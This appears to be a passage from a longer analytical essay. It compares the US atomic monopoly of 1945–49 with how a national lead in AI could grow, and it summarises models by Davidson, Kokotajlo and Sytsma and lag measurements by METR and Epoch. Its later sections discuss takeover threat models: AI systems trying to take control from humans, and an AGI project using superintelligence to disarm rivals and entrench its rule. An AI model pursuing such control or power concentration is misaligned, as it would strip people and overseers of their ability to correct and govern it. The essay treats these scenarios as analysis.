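The Joint Chiefs of Staff had no joint war plan to give their commanders until May 1948. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996), an official history, describes that plan, called HALFMOON, and its successors. In all of them, war began with a Soviet attack. Under HALFMOON, the Western troops occupying Germany would retreat to the Rhine and then to French and Italian ports for evacuation by sea. Within about fifteen days, bombers from Britain, Okinawa and the Suez area would begin atomic attacks on the Soviet Union.

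TROJAN, which the chiefs approved in January 1949, added a list of targets. American aircraft would drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. OFFTACKLE, approved that December, raised the number of bombs to 292 in the first three months. Even with that many, the planners expected that Allied armies would need about two years and some 41 American divisions to return to western Europe.

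These plans covered the forces that President Truman's tight budgets would pay for, so they don't show what the United States could have done after several years of mobilisation. But they do show why the Soviet Union had bargaining power even without atomic bombs. Its army could overrun the countries the Americans most wanted to protect.

### What 133 bombs would achieve

James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, doubted that air power alone could win a war. In October 1948 he asked the chiefs what the planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to two officers from each service under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) answered it on 12 May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*.

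The committee estimated that the attack planned in TROJAN would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another four million. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30% to 40%, though not permanently. The bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control, and it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. It also would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East. The advance would falter only later, as fuel and equipment ran short, and the committee could not say when because it did not know how much the Soviet Union had stored.

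Harmon and colleagues also called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet capacity for war, although people often quote their other findings as proof that it was weak. They thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending", and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought a long war would still be necessary, but that the bomb would help to win it with far fewer Allied casualties.

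Harmon's committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. That assumption was disputed in a bitter budget fight between the air force, which wanted bombers, and the navy, which wanted aircraft carriers. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, was certain his crews could get through. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, answered that hardly anyone knew what Soviet air defences were like, and the chiefs' own intelligence committee agreed with him.

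A new scientific evaluation group reported in February 1950 on the larger plan, OFFTACKLE. It estimated that 70% to 85% of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target area, delivering roughly 205 to 250 of the 292 bombs, if the air force first fixed shortages of bases, transport aircraft and fuel. It also estimated that 30% to 50% of the bombers would be lost. The group had so little intelligence on Soviet air defences that it had to invent two levels of defence, and it warned that the actual defences might fall outside that range.

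### Threats

The United States could have tried to use its monopoly to extract concessions without a war. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, historians now agree that Truman bombed Japan mainly to end the war. Gar Alperovitz and other historians once argued that he did so partly to intimidate Stalin, a theory the same source describes as overstated.

During the Berlin blockade, in July 1948, Truman's government sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but none of the ones sent to Britain could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union kept up the blockade until the following May, by which time the Western allies had been supplying the city by air for almost eleven months.

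Stalin had reason to doubt an American threat. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had passed on figures that let Soviet scientists estimate how few bombs the Americans had. But Soviet forces did not fire on the Berlin airlift, and fear of the bomb may be one reason. American archives cannot show what Stalin would have done if the United States had had no bomb, so they may understate how much the monopoly deterred him.

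### Preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own, as bargaining theory would lead us to expect of a side about to lose its advantage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The military historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced planning after 1945. He adds that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) later gave the main argument for preventive war, which was that effective American superiority would never be greater, even if the United States kept making more bombs than its rival.

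In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, a policy paper that ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union. The United States would pursue its aims towards the Soviet Union "by methods short of war", though the paper allowed for a war that grew out of an incident or a Soviet miscalculation.

There were practical objections too. Bombing the Soviet nuclear programme required knowing where it was, and Condit reports that in January 1950 the chiefs still listed the location of its processing plants among the things they most needed to find out. A wider attack would have started the war described in the plans, in which the Soviet army reached Paris.

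### The Baruch Plan

The third option was to give up the monopoly in return for a guarantee that nobody else would build bombs. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* traces the American proposal to a panel on which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the leading scientist. The panel's report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or run the world's facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. The plan relied more on ownership than on inspection, since no country would have a plant of its own to misuse.

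The panel left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added them. On 14 June 1946 he proposed "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would hand over its own weapons only in stages, as the controls came into force.

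Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. Over the next six months neither side changed its position. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides in private that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

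Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. The Americans would not give up their bombs before controls were working, because they had demobilised and the Soviet army was still in central Europe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin would not accept a plan that might preserve the American advantage even briefly, when he was close to having a bomb himself. He could expect better terms if he waited. A more flexible negotiator than Baruch probably could not have overcome this, although Baruch's stand on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

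An agreement under the plan would have met the definition of a settlement, because the Soviet Union could refuse without losing much and its refusal harmed American interests. The plan was at least an attempt to settle the terms while only one side had the bomb.

### How long they thought they had

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that they concluded only an international agreement could provide security after that. Groves expected the lead to last up to twenty years. By March 1948 intelligence officers had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 as the probable one.

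The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska detected the radioactivity on 3 September, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. Bush and Conant had predicted the timing almost exactly, counting from Hiroshima. The intelligence officers had about three and a half more years of evidence, but their most pessimistic date was nearly a year too late and their best guess almost four years too late.

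Officials who expected no Soviet bomb until 1953 had less reason to hurry, whether to build bombs or to reach an agreement. It is less clear that a better forecast would have led them to attack. After the Soviet test in 1949, they expanded production and decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. The United States still had a very large lead, with 299 bombs in its stockpile against the 10 to 20 that its intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1950.

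### Was the lead too small, or did Truman hold back?

The small size of the American arsenal is nearly enough to explain why the nuclear monopoly decided so little before about mid-1948. A dozen or so unassembled bombs and some thirty aircraft could have destroyed several cities, but could not have stopped the Soviet army. Two bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, but Japan had already lost its navy and was under blockade.

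By 1949, a shortage of bombs is a weaker explanation for why the monopoly did not force Soviet concessions. With 170 bombs, the United States could have killed millions of people, though whether it would have won the war is a matter of opinion. Harmon's committee was asked to assess what the bombs would do to Soviet industry, morale and armed forces, but not whether the threat of losing 70 cities would have made Stalin withdraw from Poland.

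There is also good evidence that Truman held back for reasons of his own. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, he refused to let the armed forces take custody of the bombs. He told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. That spring, his chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, had warned the other chiefs against relying on the bomb alone when nobody could be sure they would get permission to use it. Book Frontier's summary of historian Alex Wellerstein's 2025 book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, describes Truman as possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century, although politics at home and abroad limited what he could do. Secrecy also supports this explanation, because most of the politicians and voters who recoiled from striking first did not know how small the stockpile was, so its size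 cannot have been their reason.

The small American lead and Truman's restraint are hard to separate as explanations because each helped cause the other. Truman's budgets were one reason the forces were so weak, and a government bent on dominating the Soviet Union would have spent far more on bombers. The weakness also made restraint easier, since a war that would begin with the loss of France was easy to rule out. The clearest evidence of restraint would be a record of Truman turning down an attack that his advisers expected to succeed quickly and with few losses, but none of these plans described such an attack. The documents therefore support both explanations. The small lead probably mattered more at first and restraint more by 1949, but the documents cannot show what Truman would have done with a thousand bombs in 1946.

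People who study newer technologies already use this case as a precedent. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), for example, look to the Baruch Plan for lessons in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The lessons of the monopoly depend on which explanation is right. If the lead was too small, the case is little guide to a technology that gives its first holder a much larger lead or works against armies as well as cities. If Truman held back, the other side may survive a large lead, but only when the holder has similar scruples, or voters and allies who share them.

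The failure of the Baruch Plan is just as ambiguous. Stalin refused partly because he expected to catch up soon. A follower with no hope of catching up might sign almost anything, but a leader sure of keeping its advantage would have much less reason to offer an agreement.

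## Models and measurements of a national lead in AI

A country that is behind in AI can safely wait for better terms, as Stalin did, only if leads in AI tend to shrink. Researchers have modelled how a lead could grow instead, and several organisations now measure how far behind the followers are.

### Growth that speeds up

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

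Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's and would stay that way. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster. In his simplest version, a country's output at time t is

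Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k measures how strongly growth responds to size. An economy that follows this equation always grows at a rate of k times its current output. If k is 0.01, an economy with an output of 1 grows by 1% a year, and one with an output of 10 grows by 10%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
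| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

The leader's output would become infinite in year 100, so the equation must stop applying before then. Early farmers came to outnumber foragers through similar compound growth, but their growth rates did not need to rise.

The follower in the table reaches every level of output 100 years after the leader, but the same delay leaves it further and further behind in output. In a more realistic example from Davidson, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output in both countries later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson thinks economies might eventually double in weeks, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

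### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as self-sufficient, but countries trade, and a group of trading partners can grow like one large economy. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, tried to grow without trade, the countries producing the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

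He thinks the United States could reach that share, and he cites Britain as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If US output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72% of the total. The same relative growth would raise China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. The United States and its main allies already produce just over half of world output.

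The British precedent is weaker than it looks because it covers four centuries, including a long period before industrialisation. Standard estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 3% by 1700, before it had factories, so its share grew only about threefold while it industrialised and never rose much above a tenth. A threefold gain relative to the rest of the world would bring the United States to exactly half of world output, just short of a majority.

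No country makes everything it needs to grow. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Davidson imagines that the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, which cuts output everywhere to a third of what it was. The United States would still have more than half, and it might find a brief loss acceptable if output was doubling every year or faster. It might not even have to stop trading, since threatening to do so could get it terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

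This assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the United States produces 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of its production, while other countries lose only one-third of theirs. Its share then falls to 43%, and the others can outgrow it. Countries that make something the leader cannot quickly replace would have bargaining power, as the rulers of India's pepper ports did with the Portuguese.

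### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to work through a problem. Davidson thinks that graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any model whose owner sells access, and they can reverse-engineer chips and robots.

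Britain tried to prevent this kind of copying by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and was soon building spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory.

A US government with AGI might find its own companies even harder to control. AI that can design a factory is worth far more to someone who has workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American companies to compete to sell their AI abroad. The AI might, for example, instruct workers in existing German factories on how to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have the robots on its soil. To stop this, the government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, which Davidson thinks would take a large and well-coordinated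 effort. He thinks the effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend their present controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers the possibility that it would come from a small group that had seized power in the United States and wanted to dominate the world.

Davidson's last objection is about precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a single country, because its government could prevent any part from breaking away. He also doubts that it would stop a bloc held together by a shared ideology such as democracy.

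Overall, he thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it tried hard to prevent copying, but he is unsure whether it would try or whether it would succeed. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

### Resources in space

A lead based only on better technology would end when the leader ran out of things to discover and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than everyone on Earth combined.

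If a country that temporarily has 90% of world output takes 90% of the solar system's energy, its rivals may later match its technology but will have only a tenth of the energy to use it with. Space would then preserve a dominance the country already had. A country with 60% of world output could become dominant this way only by taking far more than 60% of the new resources, which might be possible if whoever arrived first could keep everyone else out. Davidson considers this plausible but does not try to settle it. Other countries would also have strong reasons to object before the first launch.

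Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of it and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. He later found it more plausible, because AI might have improved itself far beyond AGI before the nine months began and could then design much better machines.

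### Kokotajlo's mistake about leads

Davidson's example of a country that stays 14 years ahead depends on nobody copying it. Kokotajlo overlooked a similar condition in 2019, when he argued that a lead of a few years or less could be enough to take over the world.

He was responding to people who expected AI to change the world as the industrial revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries advancing together. He argued that at any time since the industrial revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the others could probably have conquered them, because its weapons would have made theirs obsolete. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads that long.

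In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) explained that his argument had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in secret ideas. Faster progress reduces the number of years ahead a leader must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but not the number of secret ideas it needs. Suppose the world discovers ten important ideas a year and the leader knows 30 that nobody else does, which puts it three years ahead. If the world speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To remain three years ahead, it would need 300 secret ideas, which amounted to a 30-year lead at the old pace.

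Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This happens if everyone keeps all their ideas secret, as in Davidson's equation. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind behind both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the delay shrinks quickly.

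Kokotajlo still thought the lead needed for conquest gets shorter as progress speeds up. He also thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research, since they depend on people, but he was no longer sure this would be enough to preserve a lead. A follower with nearly equal AI could use it to copy faster too.

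### Three gaps that widen each other

A lead can grow or shrink, depending on whether the leader's advantages build on each other faster than rivals can copy them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models this contest between a leading bloc and a following one. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when it reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. He does not assume that the leader would use it to coerce anyone.

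The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap (Δx) is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap (Δz) is how much more of its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap (Δh) is how many more chips, data centres and power supplies it has to run AI on. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three. After that has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the yearly changes are

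Technology gap: λxΔx + βΔz

Deployment gap: ρΔx + λzΔz

The numbers λx and λz describe how each gap changes by itself. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, for example by copying. A λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI widens the technology gap directly by speeding up the leader's own research, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely and learning from the results, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use.

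The lead can grow even without an intelligence explosion. When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

Suppose both gaps are 1, so the leader is about 2.7 times ahead in each. If λx and λz are both −0.2, catching up reduces each gap by 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap adds 0.3 a year to the other, so both widen by a net 0.1 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, both gaps shrink by a net 0.1 a year.

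When hardware is scarce, a bloc can use only as much AI as it has chips to run. This slows the leader down, but the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. If investment also moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, the lead widens without an intelligence explosion when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ is how strongly higher income leads to more hardware and λh is how fast a hardware lead fades by itself. For instance, if λx is −0.1, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the lead grows if β is above 0.3. Sytsma tried values of μ from 0.003, roughly the share of world output now spent on cloud computing infrastructure, to 0.1, which would resemble wartime mobilisation.

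### How often the gap becomes a hundredfold

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times. He varied how long the leader's initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded to higher productivity.

| Initial advantage | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
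|--|--|--|--|--|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

If the two incomes started equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to be 100 times as large after 20 years. In the cases in the fourth column, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's by the end.

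About 96% of the 100-fold gaps came from simulations with an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82 gaps, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two came only from the feedback between technology and deployment. Sytsma's summary for a wider audience, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to a 100-fold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

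Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before trying to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of cases without one. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might be unable to carry out such a policy.

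The high share of intelligence explosions follows largely from the range that Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive. Because λz is always negative in the simulations, any positive λx meets the condition for a widening lead. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should therefore have had an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the others did. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%, compared with about half in Sytsma's simulations.

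The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, and assumed that automating research would quadruple that rate. He also assumed that half of the improvement would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would be unavailable to the follower. These assumptions give the leader's technology extra growth of about 0.5 a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 matches that extra growth only if the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The same λx would mean slower growth if the gap were smaller and much faster growth if it were larger.

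The model sets no upper limit on the gaps, leaves out third countries and alliances, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and does what its owners intend. Sytsma notes that if large gaps were easier to close than small ones, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps at a very high level. The model is most useful for showing which quantities matter, and λx matters far more than the rest. Davidson's doubt about copying is largely about whether λx would be positive.

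### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best recent evidence on λx comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. According to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead.

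Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. That depends on whether, first, better models do more research work, second, the extra work speeds up research as a whole, and third, faster research produces better models. The evidence for the first step had become much stronger. On the second, research had sped up about twofold without running short of computing power for experiments, but a shortage could still come later. On the third, he thought part of the recent progress came from a period when improvements were unusually easy to find.

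None of this shows that λx is positive. AI could double the speed of research everywhere, and the leader would then gain nothing on a rival with equally good AI. The gap widens only if the leader's better AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's AI speeds up the follower's, and the follower doesn't obtain the results too soon. The measured lags provide some evidence on this.

### How far behind the followers are

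Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, US companies have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The leading American companies are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's table for spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google DeepMind's 157 and Anthropic's 156. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the three-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic represents less than three months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so it is uncertain which of the three was ahead.

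Open models, which anyone can download, are also close behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The average difference in score was eight points, which would take about seven months to gain at the usual pace, so the lag could be four to seven months depending on the measure. Scores jump when companies release new models, so any figure of a few months is approximate.

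The strongest open models in Epoch AI's table were Chinese, so by this measure China's lag in early 2026 was probably shorter than its seven-month average. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that it ranked third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Across the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat the OpenAI model on 19 but the Anthropic model on only 12.

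Any government with enough chips can run an open model, even if no company in its country could have built it. A country that does no AI research may therefore be only a few months behind the best public models, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores are rising and what a higher score lets someone do. A lag in months is easier to convert into a difference in ability.

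### What a few months are worth

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months for public models, mostly on software tasks. A follower that is m months behind can then do tasks that are shorter by a factor of

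2^(m/3.6)

| Lag | Example | Difference in task length |
|--|--|--|
| 3 months | Leading US companies, at most | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | Open models behind closed ones | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | China behind the US on average since 2023 | 3.8 times |
| 14 months | China's longest lag since 2023 | 15 times |

If the leader's best model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, a follower six months behind can do tasks that take a person about eight and a half hours. This estimate assumes that followers are as far behind on METR's tasks as on Epoch AI's index.

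A six-month lag mattered less in early 2025, when METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, so the lag meant a difference of only 1.8 times. If China's lag in months had stayed the same since then, the technology gap would still have widened, as the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars grows while they stay three seconds apart.

The ratios are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the leader's time horizon would be about 2.9 to 3.6 times that of a follower six months behind. The horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects the leader and the follower equally does not change the ratio between them. The doubling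 time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

It is harder to know how much a threefold difference in task length matters in a contest between countries. It may matter little if both sides' models can do a job reliably, but a great deal if only the leader's can. For example, if the follower's model can manage a day's work but not three days', it may be unable to break into a well-defended computer network, however many copies the follower runs.

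### Unreleased models and slow adoption

All these lags are between models that the public can use or that companies have chosen to describe. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while its Chinese rival releases models immediately, a measured lag of seven months is really ten. At METR's doubling time, that raises the difference in task length from about four times to about seven. The measured lag could instead be too long if Chinese companies also keep their best models private.

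Outsiders have few ways to check measurements of an AI lead. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. A government estimating a rival's secret AI could be as wrong, in either direction, as American intelligence officers were about the first Soviet bomb.

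Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy, since rivals cannot train on its answers. But the company then gives up revenue it needs to buy chips. Davidson expects the leading country to face the same choice between income and secrecy. So far, competition has pushed American companies to sell.

A lead in models is worth less if the leader's economy takes years to use them. To estimate how fast a lead in deployment fades, Sytsma used the adoption of smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of users. If the leader needs two years to put a new model to work in its factories, a follower that gets an equally good model seven months later but adopts it in one year will be using it five months before the leader.

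According to Caixin Global, Stanford's AI Index puts the United States ahead in private AI investment, at $286 billion, and China ahead in robots. Sytsma's summary says that DeepSeek's cheaper methods narrowed the technology gap but did not give China the chips to use AI as widely as the United States, so the gaps between the two countries can move in different directions at once.

A company can use a new model for AI research the day it finishes training it, and a government could use one to break into foreign computers almost as quickly. Farms, factories and armies will take much longer to put new models to use. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to matter in research and hacking, and in research the leader could use its better models to extend its lead.

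## Strategic arguments on whether terms could still be agreed after transformative AI

A leader that used better AI to extend its lead might still need something from others. Its needs, and the threats others could make, would depend on who was in the contest. A state competing with other states would have to deal with their nuclear weapons and with foreign suppliers. A small group trying to rule its own country would face soldiers who might disobey and workers who might strike. AI systems trying to take control from humans would, at least at first, run on machines that humans could switch off. The arrival of AI could therefore decide one of these contests without deciding the others.

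### How the first AGI project could end up governing the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author does not plan to develop further, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government. Whoever runs the project decides what its AI will obey. In the simplest arrangement, the project's own board has final authority over the AI and over every later system it helps to build. If an intelligence explosion follows, the project soon becomes the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. It could then automate almost the whole economy, build a robot army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building similar systems. It might choose to share power, but nobody could force it to.

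The argument holds only if progress is fast, continues for a long time and needs little from outsiders. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but says nobody knows how fast or how concentrated it would be. It also allows that bottlenecks could slow progress and competitors could soon catch up. It considers a private company the least likely to end up in charge, because the company's government could monitor and seize it.

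A lead of even a few years could determine the long-run outcome if the leader used it to make its rule permanent. In Forethought's essay on lock-in, MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead and describes how it could stay ahead. The leader could train an AI to understand a constitution, put that AI in charge of the army and police, and store copies in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

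MacAskill's other mechanisms would remove what ended most past regimes. If rulers did not age, there would be no succession struggles. Rulers could also design AI systems, and perhaps children, to agree with them, and people could alter their own minds so that they never gave up their beliefs. Once there was nothing important left to invent, no new weapon could upset the balance of power.

Some of these mechanisms could also protect the weak. If defence became much easier than attack, as MacAskill thinks it might between distant star systems, small powers could keep what they had indefinitely. A division of space negotiated beforehand would then last as long as one imposed by a conqueror.

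### What the states behind could threaten

A country with far better AI would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear-armed rival would have some bargaining power even if it were sure to lose a war. To remove that threat, the leading country would have to disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, including those on submarines, which are very hard to find.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes an illustrative scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. Navies would then face a century's worth of advances every decade, while the United States was still putting its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines into service. Even if the leading country could find a rival's submarines, it would need sensors and weapons across whole oceans to sink them, and a rival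 that saw it building these could add missiles elsewhere.

Nuclear weapons would protect a country's independence better than they would protect its share of the world's wealth. A threat to retaliate against an invasion is believable. It is harder to believe that a government would start a nuclear war because another country had claimed most of the sun's energy or refused to share its best AI model.

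Forethought also mentions the threat of withholding parts that the leader needs to make chips. Other countries could demand the leading model's weights in return for supplying them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. But the leader could keep using the chips it already had. If they were enough for another year of research, its AI might find a way to replace the missing parts before the shortage mattered. Suppliers would therefore have to make their threat early, while it was still unclear whether the lead would be decisive.

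Factories might give other countries bargaining power for longer. China accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and a leader with excellent designs would still need others to build its robots and power stations until it had enough robots to build more of them without help. Followers would also have their own AI, probably some months behind the leader's, which they could use to defend their computer networks and copy the leader's methods.

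All of these threats would remain useful longer if countries were slow to adopt AI. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

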